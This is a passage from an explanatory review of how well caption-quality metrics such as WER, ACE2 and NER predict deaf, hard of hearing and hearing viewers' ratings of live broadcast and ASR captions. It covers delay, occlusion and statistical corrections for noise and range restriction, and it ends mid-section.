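DHH viewers may also miss errors that WER counts, because a believable wrong word can go unnoticed. In the main study, hearing viewers were considerably more likely than DHH viewers to say that the broadcast captions had too many errors. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues also cite a BBC study in which people who used their hearing while watching were much less tolerant of errors. A metric based on the spoken words may thus match viewers' ratings more closely when the viewers can hear those words.

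#### Speaker labels

The lack of speaker labels was a major complaint among deaf, hard of hearing and hearing viewers. One deaf participant described having to look up from the captions to see whose turn it was to talk. Missing labels and late captions make each other worse, because when captions are late, the person moving their lips may no longer be the person whose words are on the screen.

The more people there are on screen, the harder it is for viewers to follow who is talking. Amin, Mendis and colleagues note in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers' Preference for Speaker Identifier Type* (2022) that abrupt interruptions and frequent changes of speaker make this especially hard. Captioners can identify the speaker by writing a name or mark in the text, or by placing the caption near the speaker.

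None of the four metrics takes speaker labels into account, but the researchers had told viewers to consider speaker identification when judging quality, along with accuracy, missing captions, timing and whether the captions hid important content. The ratings therefore covered more than the metrics measured, which explains part of the gap between scores and ratings. The instruction was still reasonable, since people watching at home also need to know who is speaking.

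#### Speed and divided attention

Most viewers were comfortable with the captions' speed, but a substantial minority found them too fast or too wordy. A few older participants said they now read more slowly. One deaf viewer found the news comfortable to read but struggled with the text during events and activities.

Captions can score well on WER and still be too fast for some of their readers. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues report that American guidelines assumed an average DHH reading speed of 140 words a minute, while people normally speak at about 170. Captions that include every word have a WER of 0%. If a captioner cuts the text from 170 to 140 words a minute, at least 30 of every 170 words are missing, and WER rises to at least 18%, even if the captioner left out only padding. That is worse than the average for CBS News.

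Viewers do not always prefer condensed captions, however. Thompson and colleagues describe later work in which some of the same researchers used language models to shorten captions, but found that keeping every word and slowing down the video helped viewers more. They also cite a study in which DHH people preferred word-for-word captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one. WER measures only accuracy, but in *Colour commentary versus gameplay captions of live fast-paced sports*, Nam, Karam and colleagues (2023) name accuracy, delay and speed as the three main influences on satisfaction with live captions, and argue that captioners cannot avoid trading one against another.

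Deaf viewers also have to look away from the picture to read the captions, whereas hearing viewers can listen while watching a race. One participant found this so hard in a fast clip that they "gave up" on the captions and watched the action. Another could not connect the captions with the rapidly changing scenes because the text described an earlier event. The voice-over made this clear, but the viewer had apparently missed that context.

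Fewer captions may be better for sports broadcasts. Thompson and colleagues cite research by Nam and others in which showing fewer captions helped DHH viewers understand the game.

### Captions that cover the picture

Captions with a perfect transcript can still cover something the viewer needs to see. Participants in the 2024 study complained that captions covered headlines, place names and information about the race in *The Amazing Race*. One said they would turn the captions off to see what was behind them and then turn them back on.

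Researchers call this occlusion. It does not affect WER, because moving a caption does not change its words. To help build better metrics, Amin and Huenerfauth (2021), in *Perspectives of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Viewers on Live-TV Caption Quality*, set out to learn which features of captions besides the wording are associated with DHH viewers' judgements. Researchers in this area studied occlusion as one of these features.

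How researchers ask about occlusion affects the answer. In an early study, DHH participants only imagined how bad it would be if captions covered various parts of the screen. For *Watch It, Don't Imagine It* (Al Amin, Hassan and colleagues, 2022), 24 DHH participants watched captioned videos and rated the captions. The researchers used regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome, to find which kinds of covered content went with lower ratings. For several types of programme, their metric, built from these ratings, predicted the severity of occlusion better than the one based on imagined cases.

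The importance of each part of the screen also changes during a programme. In *Understanding How Deaf and Hard of Hearing Viewers Visually Explore Captioned Live TV News*, Al Amin, Hassan and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 16 deaf and 3 hard of hearing people as they watched 28 news clips from nine channels. The researchers made two versions of each clip, one with captions in the top third of the screen and one with captions in the bottom third. They marked the position of every face, headline and logo, and measured how long people looked at each one.

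Viewers paid most attention to the discussion topic and the scrolling headlines at the beginning of a story, and gradually less after that. They kept looking at the faces of speakers and listeners throughout. One participant explained that you can learn a lot about the context from facial expressions and body language. Viewers glanced only occasionally at the speaker's name and the programme title, and hardly ever at the channel logo, clock and temperature.

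The researchers concluded that captions should never cover faces and should keep clear of headlines, especially during the first few seconds. Captions may cover a speaker's name for a while if viewers can read it between captions. A metric could use these findings to penalise the same overlap more at some moments than at others. It would need the video as well as the transcript, so it would be harder to calculate than WER.

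### Why viewers faulted "99% accurate" captions

The offline captions in the main study scored better than the broadcast captions, but viewers still found fault with them. After each set of four clips, viewers rated their agreement with six complaints, such as that the captions had too many errors or were too fast, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). No average rating was significantly below 2, even for the offline captions.

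This result is less bad than it sounds, because an average near 2 means that people generally disagreed with a complaint, but not strongly. A viewer who saw four decent clips and one small mistake might reasonably choose 2. In the pilot, half the viewers reported errors in two of the Rev clips, but the question was whether they had noticed any errors at all, which may have encouraged some to say yes.

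Some of the errors may also have been real. At 170 words a minute, a 35-second clip contains about 100 words, so captions with exactly 99% accuracy would have about one wrong word per clip. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues point out that two careful transcribers can write down the same speech differently, which is why captioning companies don't promise 100% accuracy.

Several viewers also thought that some captions were early or late, although the researchers had matched them to the sound. The comments were about roll-up captions, and the researchers suspect that individual words did not appear at quite the right moment. Anyone who is listening or lip-reading can notice a small mismatch.

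Participants disagreed about how captions should look. One found the text too big because it covered the background, while another disliked small captions. Some preferred roll-up captions for action scenes, and others found the moving text tiring, so no single version could have earned a perfect score from all of them. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues suggest letting viewers choose the placement, style and speed of captions, and perhaps how much text they contain.

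### Errors that lower opinions of the speaker

Caption errors can also affect what viewers think of the person talking. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, tested this with 207 people in the United States, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person watched two one-minute excerpts from TED talks by Indian entrepreneurs with the sound on. One excerpt had accurate subtitles and the other had subtitles from Google Meet, the most error-prone of the seven speech recognition services they tried.

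The subtitles with errors had WERs between 21% and 39%, with an average of 32%, calculated from the published scores. In one, "So I left my corporate job" became "So I met my pocket job". The researchers also used an AI voice generator to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent, so they could compare accents without changing the speaker's face or gestures.

Viewers rated the speaker and the content on five-point scales:

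| Subtitles | Speaker, American accent | Speaker, Indian accent | Content, American accent | Content, Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.88 | 3.98 | 4.26 | 4.21 |
| With errors | 3.43 | 3.48 | 3.80 | 3.87 |

The speakers seemed less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles contained errors, even though these viewers could hear the correct words and did not depend on the text. Because the researchers assigned the subtitles at random, this is stronger evidence that errors cause lower ratings than a correlation across television clips would be.

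This doesn't mean that WER predicts how much ratings will fall. Kadoma and colleagues compared accurate subtitles with very poor ones, so their results cannot show whether halving the errors would halve the drop in ratings, or whether a few absurd mistakes caused most of it. Television viewers also noticed the large difference between offline and broadcast captions, but their ratings of individual broadcast clips were much harder to predict.

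The speaker's accent made no significant difference to the effect of the errors, but the study tested this only weakly. When other people rated the accents from 0 (not American) to 100 (American), the "American" voices averaged only 27, against 18 for the Indian ones. Speakers whose accents cause more recognition errors could still suffer more in practice, because their subtitles would be worse.

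An earlier study (Kim and others, 2024) found that subtitle errors did not affect opinions of the speaker or the content. Kadoma and colleagues think their own experiment could detect such an effect because it kept the speaker's appearance and delivery the same. They did not ask whether viewers blamed the speaker or the software for the mistakes.

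## Can one metric judge both broadcast and machine-made captions?

No metric yet judges both well. In September 2026, Thompson and colleagues published a comparison of WER, ACE2 and NER with thousands of viewers' ratings. All three metrics predicted ratings of broadcast captions fairly well and ratings of ASR captions much less well. The ASR captions had a far lower WER than the broadcast captions, but viewers rated the two about the same. Caption delay affected ratings the most, and none of the three metrics accounts for it.

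Broadcasters are replacing human captioners with ASR, and some say the machines make no more errors than people do. Deaf consumer groups in the United States want regulators to use technology-neutral metrics, which would be equally fair and informative whatever method produced the captions. Without such a metric, a broadcaster could meet a quality standard by changing its captioning method, even if viewers noticed no improvement.

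### How the study worked

Thompson and colleagues recorded live programmes from a cable service in the Washington area and selected 70 clips of up to two minutes from news, financial programmes, sport, talk shows and competitions. Each clip had two sets of captions. One was the broadcast original, and the other came from AppTek, a company that supplies ASR captions to American broadcasters. The researchers showed both sets with and without a delay:

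| Captions | In sync | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Retimed to match the sound | Original delay, 8.5 seconds on average |
| ASR | Matched to the sound | About 2 seconds |

This made 280 versions. In an online survey, 216 people each rated 16 clips, four from each condition, and 86 of them came back to rate another 16. This produced 4,832 ratings, or about 17 per version, roughly twice as many as in the 2024 study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues. About 58% of the participants described themselves as deaf and 13% as hearing, and most of the others were hard of hearing or had lost their hearing later in life. Because paid online surveys attract impostors, the researchers interviewed online volunteers by video before admitting them.

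Participants could turn the sound on or off, replay clips, and change the size, colour and position of the captions. Nearly half moved the captions. Letting participants adjust the captions made it less likely that dislike of the layout would affect the ratings, as it may have in 2024.

The reference transcripts were offline captions that a captioning company had prepared and the NER evaluators had corrected. Two certified evaluators agreed on every NER error. They followed American style guidelines from 2008, when stenography was still considered the gold standard.

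### WER matched its costlier rivals on broadcast captions

For captions in sync with the sound, the scores had these correlations with each clip's average quality rating:

| Metric | Broadcast captions | ASR captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

The NER figures are positive because a higher NER score is better. By the rough calculation used for the 2024 study, the clip with the lower WER would be the better-rated one in 74% of pairs of broadcast clips and 63% of pairs of ASR clips.

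In 2024, WER had a correlation of only −0.44 with ratings of roll-up captions, and ACE2 appeared to do better. Thompson and colleagues later tested broadcast captions in the same roll-up style and found that WER did about as well as ACE2, whose correlation had hardly changed. They suggest that their larger sample made the correlations less sensitive to individual videos.

The two studies' results are broadly compatible, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The correlation of −0.44, from 36 clips, has an interval of about −0.13 to −0.67, and the correlation of −0.69, from 70 clips, has an interval of −0.54 to −0.79. The strengths of the ACE2 and NER correlations also fall within the second interval, so that study gives no reason to rank any of the three metrics above the others.

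NER, which British and Canadian regulators have adopted, predicted ratings no better than WER, even though it requires the extra work of checking speaker labels and punctuation. The researchers had expected it to do better.

NER's extra detail may have helped so little because NER and WER put the clips from each source in a similar order. In the published scores for the 70 clips, the two metrics have a correlation of about −0.76 for broadcast captions and −0.83 for ASR captions. Clips with many wrong words usually have many other faults too.

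### Half the errors, but the same rating

WER and NER disagree much more when the comparison is between broadcast and ASR captions. The last column of this table gives the size of each gap in standard deviations:

| Measure | Broadcast | ASR | Better result | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 33.8% | 17.2% | ASR | 0.86 |
| ACE2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | ASR | 0.46 |
| NER | 95.28 | 94.34 | Broadcast | 0.25 |
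| Quality rating | 5.09 | 5.20 | No clear difference | 0.13 |

The ASR captions had half the WER of the broadcast captions, but viewers rated them only 0.1 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. WER is therefore biased in favour of ASR, as an automated grader might be in favour of one assistant's style. ACE2 has a smaller bias in the same direction. NER has the smallest bias of the three, in favour of the broadcast captions.

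Because of these biases, a regulator's choice of metric would decide which captioning method looked better, although viewers had no clear preference. If captions had to have a WER of 20% or less, 51 of the 70 clips would pass with ASR captions but only 17 with broadcast captions. Under the NER standard of 98, 4 clips would pass with ASR captions and 11 with broadcast captions.

One financial clip, f06, helps to explain the disagreement. Its broadcast captions have a WER of 22.5% but an excellent NER score of 98.8. Per 100 words, that NER score means 1.2 points of deductions, equivalent to fewer than five minor errors, while the WER means more than 22 errors. The scores can both be right if the captioner shortened what people said, because NER penalizes omissions much less than WER does. The clip's ASR captions have a WER of just 5.1%, but their NER score is slightly worse, at 98.17.

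In a news clip, n05, the broadcast and ASR captions have almost the same WER (26.6% and 27.9%). Their NER scores are 98.85 and 93.07, which means that the evaluators deducted six times as many points from the ASR captions. In a talk show clip, t12, the ASR captions have a WER of 2.2%, the lowest of all 70, but their NER score of 97.18 is still below the standard. Many of the deductions for ASR captions were for things that WER ignores, such as speaker labels, punctuation and descriptions of sounds.

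WER and NER often disagree about which captions are better. The ASR captions have the lower WER in 53 of the 70 clips, while the broadcast captions have the higher NER score in 42. The metrics disagree in 26 clips, always with the ASR captions better on WER and the broadcast captions better on NER.

The gap also varies between types of programme, as these averages from the published scores show:

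| Genre | WER, broadcast | WER, ASR | NER, broadcast | NER, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions | 27.1% | 29.9% | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| Financial | 44.6% | 9.8% | 94.5 | 96.7 |
| News | 15.2% | 11.0% | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Sport | 41.2% | 21.5% | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Talk shows | 38.0% | 14.1% | 94.7 | 94.5 |

For financial programmes, viewers agreed with the metrics and rated the broadcast captions much lower than the ASR captions. Some of the overall WER gap therefore reflects a difference that viewers noticed. But in competitions, the ASR captions had a slightly higher WER. A regulator could not make WER neutral by adding 17 points to every ASR score, because this would penalise ASR captions in competitions, where they have no WER advantage.

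### Telling good ASR captions from bad ones

A metric could be free of bias between sources and still predict ratings of ASR captions poorly. WER accounts for 47% of the variation in ratings of broadcast captions but only 15% for ASR captions. ACE2 accounts for 40% and 8%, respectively. If the true correlations were equal for both sources, gaps this large would arise by chance only about 1% to 3% of the time, by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of captions as independent. The ASR captions also varied less in WER, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation.

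Thompson and colleagues did not expect this, because the developers of WER and ACE2 had speech recognition in mind.

The metrics can also rank the ASR captions of individual clips differently. A sports clip, s01, and a talk show clip, t14, have almost the same WER (19.5% and 19.3%). The sports captions are much worse by ACE2 (1.10 against 0.50) but much better by NER (96.5 against 91.0).

WER may still be useful when ASR captions differ a lot. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, 25 DHH people watched a ten-minute German science video in four parts, whose captions had WERs of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They found the 2% and 5% parts significantly easier to understand than the 10% and 15% parts. The differences between 2% and 5%, and between 10% and 15%, were not significant. However, each WER level came with a different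 part of the video, and the captions with fewer wrong words also had fewer punctuation and capitalization errors, so WER may explain only part of the difference.

### What the comparison covers

All the ASR captions in the 2026 study came from one company, and another recogniser might produce a different gap. Thompson and colleagues argue that the metrics still can't be considered technology-neutral, because such a metric would have to work for every vendor, including this one.

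Only the broadcasters know which broadcast captions came from stenographers, respeakers or ASR. The study therefore compares the captions delivered by a cable service in Washington with the output of one ASR company, rather than human captioning with machine captioning. If ASR produced some of the broadcast captions, the difference between human and machine captioning could be larger than the study suggests. Broadcast captions can also pick up errors on their way from the captioner to the viewer. The researchers excluded clips with obviously garbled text, but less obvious errors may have remained.

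The participants all lived in the United States. Women, deaf people and people with a college education were overrepresented, while hard of hearing people and people who do not sign were underrepresented. The balance between deaf and hard of hearing participants matters most for the results on delay.

### Late captions

Delay does not change a caption's WER, ACE2 or NER score. *Ameliorating the quality issues in live subtitling* (Lambourne, 2017) notes that an NER assessor would normally comment on delay, but the comment does not affect the score.

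In the 2026 study, the original delay lowered the average rating of the broadcast captions from 5.09 to 3.66. The two-second delay lowered the average rating of the ASR captions from 5.20 to 4.81. Both drops are roughly 0.2 points per second, although nobody has shown that each second of delay lowers the rating by the same amount. Broadcast clips with longer delays tended to lose more points (r = −0.55), so the length of the delay accounts for about 30% of the variation in the drop.

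With realistic delays, ASR captions scored 1.14 points higher than broadcast captions, compared with 0.1 points when both were in sync. On these figures, if a broadcaster switched to ASR and its ratings rose, most of the improvement would come from captions arriving sooner. If its WER also fell, the broadcaster might credit the improvement to better accuracy instead.

Many participants called delay the most frustrating thing about live captions. One found captions with mistakes easier to follow than late ones, unless a large chunk was missing. Another considered a delay of up to one second reasonable. The researchers did not test that limit, and they left it to future studies to find the point at which a delay becomes unacceptable.

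The two-second delay was also easier for viewers than some live ASR would be. The researchers created it by shifting the timing of finished captions, so the delay hardly varied and viewers never saw words change on the screen.

#### Who minds the delay most

Hard of hearing viewers rated the broadcast captions about two points lower when they were delayed than when they were in sync. Across all participants, the drop was 1.43 points. Deaf viewers minded the delay less than hard of hearing and hearing viewers did. The difference between the groups was clear, but Thompson and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and only 28 hearing people took part in it.

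This is probably because people who can hear some of the speech use it together with the captions. Armstrong, Brown and colleagues, who studied subtitles at the BBC, explain in *Understanding the Diverse Needs of Subtitle Users* (2016) that reading a word can help a person recognise it in the sound. One of their participants said that "the hearing only works if I'm reading". Late captions cannot help in this way, and they compete with the words the viewer is hearing. In an informal survey that Lambourne describes, some hard of hearing viewers muted the sound to cope with delayed subtitles.

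An earlier BBC study tried to measure how much delay and accuracy each matter. Lambourne reports that people who watched with sound were more sensitive to delay and less sensitive to text errors than people who watched without it. This agrees with the account by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues mentioned earlier on delay but contradicts it on errors. The 2026 results support both accounts on delay, but the effect of hearing on tolerance for errors is less certain.

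The average penalty for delay therefore depends on who takes part in a study. In surveys for the BBC, around 90% of people using subtitles had the sound on. In Thompson and colleagues' study, only 57% of participants said they use sound with captions at all, and 28% said they always do. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the BBC figure covers everyone who uses subtitles, including many people without hearing difficulties. Still, late captions may bother the general audience more than the 2026 averages suggest.

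### Trading accuracy for speed

Captioners need time to work. Lambourne points out that correcting one error can cause another or make a respeaker fall behind, so a longer delay might give viewers better text.

The German researchers tested one version of this idea with hearing volunteers who corrected ASR captions in groups of three while a video played. In some groups, all three heard the sound at the same time. In others, one heard it immediately, one 10 seconds later and one 20 seconds later, so that the later volunteers could catch what the earlier ones had missed. The original captions had a WER of 9.3%. Groups without a delay reduced it to 6.2% on average, and groups with staggered delays to 6.5%, so staggering brought no benefit. But there were only five groups of each kind, and all worked on the same video.

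The DHH participants in that project rated accuracy 6.2 out of 7 for importance, on average, and delay 5.4. The median was 7 for both, but ratings of delay varied much more. Some participants relied on captions alone while others combined them with hearing, which may explain the disagreement about delay.

ASR involves the same choice on a much shorter timescale. A recogniser that waits a little longer can use more of the speech that follows a word before it outputs that word. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports that its live speech recogniser, with a delay setting of 480 milliseconds, performs as well as Whisper, which works on complete recordings.

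A delay setting isn't the same as the time a viewer waits. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, measured the time from the end of each spoken word until the recogniser committed to it. At the 480-millisecond setting, the median was 1.17 seconds. Zheng then trained the model further with a reward for both accurate and early words, and compared the two versions on eight sets of English recordings:

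| Delay setting | Original: median wait | Original: WER | Retrained: median wait | Retrained: WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.77 s | 12.67% | 0.74 s | 8.76% |
| 240 ms | 0.93 s | 9.57% | 0.86 s | 8.18% |
| 480 ms | 1.17 s | 8.31% | 1.04 s | 7.84% |
| 960 ms | 1.65 s | 7.77% | 1.53 s | 7.66% |

For the original model, waiting 0.16 seconds longer than the minimum lowers WER by 3.1 percentage points. The last step in the table adds almost half a second and lowers WER by only 0.5 points. The retrained model starts from a lower WER, so it gains even less by waiting.

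A recogniser can also reduce delay by pausing only when its confidence in a word is low. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026) used this method to cut the median delay from 860 to 306 milliseconds at the same WER. The method can't catch errors made with high confidence, such as some confusions between words that sound alike. Speed still reduces accuracy in other systems. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), English WER is 13.38% with a delay of 400 milliseconds and 11.78% when the system doesn't have to work live.

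These engineers judged accuracy by WER and did not ask viewers for their opinions in any of the experiments. WER predicts ratings of ASR captions poorly, so viewers might not notice a fall from 8.8% to 7.7%. The waits are still far shorter than the usual delays on American television, so speech recognition alone does not require delays that long. Thompson and colleagues urge broadcasters to check every step between the captioner and the viewer for avoidable delay.

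Broadcasters can sometimes improve speed and accuracy together. Armstrong and colleagues describe how British news programmes began to take subtitles from the presenter's autocue script, which made the text more accurate and synchronised it with the speech. This doesn't work for live interviews. Lambourne says that in 2015 broadcasters piloted another method, which gives the subtitler the sound before the programme is encoded for transmission so that subtitling can start earlier.

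A regulator can also measure delay separately instead of expecting an accuracy score to reflect it. In *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* (2013), the British broadcasting regulator Ofcom required broadcasters to report the speed of live subtitles, their average delay and range of delays, and the number and type of errors. Software may make such checks easier. *Subtitle Quality Monitoring* describes a prototype that measures delay and missing words minute by minute, and that has detected live subtitles arriving more than a minute late.

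## How much of a weak correlation comes from the way the test was run?

A metric can correlate weakly with ratings because it measures the wrong thing or because of how the study was run. Any correlation will be weaker if each clip has few ratings or if the clips differ little on the metric. By rough calculation, these two problems account for about three quarters of the difference between WER's 2024 and 2026 correlations for broadcast captions. ASR captions vary less in WER than broadcast captions do, but this accounts for less than half of the gap in correlation between them. Neither problem explains why WER favours ASR captions.

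The corrected correlations below were calculated from published figures. The studies do not report them, and they hold only under the assumptions given with them.

### Noise in the ratings

In the 2024 study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, each broadcast clip had one average rating in pop-on style and another in roll-up style. Different viewers supplied the two averages, with about eight people behind each. The captions had the same words in both styles, yet the ratings of some clips differ greatly:

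| Clip | WER | Pop-on rating | Roll-up rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (CBS News) | 10.8% | 3.00 | 5.57 |
| 22 (Fox 5 DC) | 51.9% | 5.38 | 4.57 |
| 23 (Fox 5 DC) | 52.6% | 1.17 | 2.44 |

WER ranks clip 12 as far better than clip 22. Pop-on viewers rated clip 22 higher by 2.4 points, while roll-up viewers rated clip 12 higher by one point. The rating gap between clips 22 and 23, which have almost the same WER, halved from 4.2 points in pop-on style to 2.1 in roll-up.

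Differences like these are not surprising with so few viewers. In the pilot study, the ratings of a typical clip had a standard deviation of over 1.5 points, and Thompson and colleagues (2026) report standard deviations of 1.5 to 2 points or more for many of their clips. An average of eight such ratings has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. A clip that happens to get several harsh viewers will look worse than it is.

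### The noise ceiling

Suppose a metric gave every clip exactly the rating that an unlimited number of viewers would give it on average. Its correlation with the ratings of a small panel would still be below 1, because the panel's averages contain noise. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, defines the noise ceiling as the correlation that such a perfect predictor would reach:

ceiling = √(V_true / V_observed)

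V_observed is the variance across clips of each clip's average rating. V_true is the part that comes from real differences between clips, and the rest is noise. The ratio V_true / V_observed is the reliability of the ratings.

Nobody can observe V_true directly, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to have two groups rate the same items. Their ratings share the real differences between items but not the noise, so the correlation between the groups' averages estimates the reliability. The other way needs only one group. Dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averaging over all items, gives the noise variance, which is subtracted from V_observed to estimate V_true. Cumlin compared the two methods on four datasets by splitting the raters in half. They agreed closely on three, including film ratings, where both gave 0.73.

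Once the reliabilities are known, a correlation can be corrected for attenuation, the weakening that noise causes:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same product to set a ceiling for models whose predictions vary between versions. The ceiling for an automated grader whose scores vary between runs would also include both terms. WER's reliability can be taken as 1, since recalculating it gives the same result.

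#### Applying it to the 2024 ratings

Across the 36 broadcast clips, the average ratings for pop-on and roll-up captions correlate at 0.55. If caption style makes no difference to how viewers rank the clips, 0.55 is the reliability of each set of ratings, and the strongest correlation a metric could have with either set is √0.55, or about 0.742. Dividing by that ceiling changes WER's correlation with the pop-on ratings from −0.359 to −0.48, and ACE2's from −0.630 to −0.85.

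The assumption about style may be wrong. Neither style was better on average, but one could still suit particular clips, and the researchers had converted the broadcast captions to pop-on style automatically. If style did affect the ratings of some clips, 0.55 understates the reliability. The one-group method avoids this problem. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points, it gives a ceiling of 0.78 to 0.88. The corrected correlations are then −0.41 to −0.46 for WER and −0.71 to −0.81 for ACE2.

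Averaging each clip's two ratings also reduces noise, without any correction. The correlation with this average is −0.45 for WER and −0.66 for ACE2, calculated from the published correlations and the spread of the ratings. WER therefore remains a moderate predictor on this data however the noise is handled.

The ceiling is also uncertain. With only 36 clips, the true correlation between the two styles could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.74, which puts the ceiling between 0.52 and 0.86. If the ceiling were 0.52, ACE2's corrected correlation would be below −1, which is impossible. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items for this kind of estimate.

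#### How many ratings are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability grows with the number of ratings:

reliability of k ratings = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of a single rating. A reliability of 0.55 with eight ratings implies an r₁ of about 0.13. That is close to the 0.138 in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which compared a model with people's ratings of how safe images looked. There the ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

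Other kinds of judgement are less noisy. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics, the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.72 to 0.84. Reliability also depends on the items, because even a little noise can change the order of items that are nearly equal in quality. In one of Cumlin's speech-quality datasets, averages of four ratings had a reliability of 0.80, while in another, averages of about nine had less than 0.3.

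The 2026 study had about 17 ratings per clip. If each rating were as reliable as in 2024, that many ratings would raise the ceiling on the correlation from 0.74 to 0.85, and the 2024 correlation between WER and ratings of roll-up captions would strengthen from −0.44 to −0.50. The 2026 correlation for broadcast captions, which were also roll-up, was −0.69, so the extra ratings would explain only about a quarter of the difference between the two studies.

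Averaging over larger groups has a similar effect. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared automated graders with workers' ratings and found that the average ratings had a reliability of only 0.09 for single occupations but 0.73 for families of occupations. The corresponding ceilings on correlation are about 0.30 and 0.85, although the paper warns that such a ceiling depends on its assumptions and does not apply to every comparison. Noise is therefore one reason a metric can agree well with people about whole systems but poorly about single outputs.

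#### The ceiling is not a human score

A single rater would fall far short of the highest correlation a model could reach. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated language learners' fluency. Their average was so reliable that a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99, but one trained rater correlated with it at only about 0.62.

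The expected correlation between one additional viewer's ratings and the average rating is the square root of the product of r₁ and the reliability of the average. For the 2024 captions, that is √(0.13 × 0.55), or about 0.27. WER's correlations were stronger, at −0.36 and −0.44, so on this estimate WER predicted a clip's average rating somewhat better than one more viewer would have. This is a low standard, because a single viewer's rating reveals little about a clip.

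### How precise are the correlations?

A correlation from a few dozen clips is imprecise even if the ratings are perfect, because a different selection of clips would give a different result. The usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is to transform r into a quantity whose error is close to normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The interval is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of clips. For WER in pop-on style, z is −0.376 and the margin is 0.341, so the interval runs from −0.717 to −0.035. This converts back to correlations from −0.61 to −0.03, so WER may have been a fairly good predictor in 2024 or a nearly useless one.

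For broadcast captions in 2026, with 70 clips, the interval is −0.54 to −0.79. The two intervals barely overlap, but overlap is only a rough guide to whether two results differ. If the true correlations were equal, a gap as large as the one between the 2024 pop-on and 2026 results would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the 2024 roll-up result, which is the fairer comparison, the figure is 8%.

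These calculations assume that each clip was sampled independently from television. The 2024 clips came from only four programmes, and clips from one programme tend to share a captioner and a style of speech, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Recruiting more viewers would not solve this, because n is the number of clips.

Separate intervals are also a poor way to compare two metrics tested on the same clips. Noise lowers the highest correlation either metric can reach, so it cannot explain why ACE2 did better than WER in 2024. WER and ACE2 scores correlated at about 0.87 across the clips. In a test that accounts for this, a lead as large as ACE2's would arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000 for pop-on captions and about 1 time in 4 for roll-up captions. But much of ACE2's lead for pop-on captions came from the nine Fox 5 clips, and the test treats those as independent too.

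### Range restriction

Medical schools in Austria select students by an entrance examination, and only those admitted receive grades. The examination may appear to predict these students' grades poorly, because nearly all of them did well in it. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, call this direct range restriction, because the schools select on the predictor itself. Range restriction is indirect if they select on something related to the predictor, such as an interview.

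The standard correction, by the psychologist Thorndike, is

r_corrected = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where u is the standard deviation of the predictor in the full range divided by its standard deviation in the restricted sample. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the points scatter equally around it along the whole range.

#### The 2017 study

Kafle and Huenerfauth kept WER between about 25% and 30% in their 2017 test and found a correlation of 0.11 with the ratings. Suppose WER predicts ratings as well as it did for broadcast captions in 2026, where the correlation was −0.69 and WER had a standard deviation of 18 points. Within a five-point window, the standard deviation of WER is about 1.4 points if the texts are evenly spread, and 2.5 at most. The formula then gives an expected correlation with a magnitude of only 0.08 to 0.13.

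A fairly good metric would therefore have produced the 2017 result. The comparison is rough because the 2017 participants rated single sentences and the researchers used Spearman's correlation, but the 0.11 they found is not evidence that WER fails over its normal range.

Choosing texts for their contrasts strengthens a correlation. When the same researchers tested ACE and ACE2 on texts that no program had picked for contrast, ACE's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.39 and ACE2's fell from 0.87 to 0.55. By Thorndike's formula, a difference in spread would explain both drops if the scores had been about 2.6 times as spread out in the 2017 texts, which a program had picked for contrast. Other differences between the two studies may also have contributed.

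#### The 2024 and 2026 studies

*Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* points out that range restriction also makes studies disagree with each other, because each has a different spread. WER had a standard deviation of about 13 points in the 2024 clips and 18 in the 2026 broadcast clips. The following calculation adjusts the 2024 roll-up results for the number of ratings and then for the spread:

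| Correlation with ratings | WER | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, as reported | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Adjusted to 17 ratings per clip | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Also adjusted to the 2026 spread | −0.63 | −0.73 |
| 2026, as reported | −0.69 | −0.63 |

For WER, the two adjustments remove about three quarters of the difference between the studies, and chance could easily account for the rest. The wider spread of Thompson and colleagues' clips probably mattered at least as much as their larger sample, which they suggested as an explanation.

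For ACE2, the same adjustments predict a stronger correlation than the 2026 result. This difference is also small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that ACE2 is the better metric for television.

#### Broadcast and ASR captions

Range restriction might also explain why the metrics did worse on ASR captions, if those captions differed less from one another. This table adjusts the ASR correlations to the spread of the broadcast captions:

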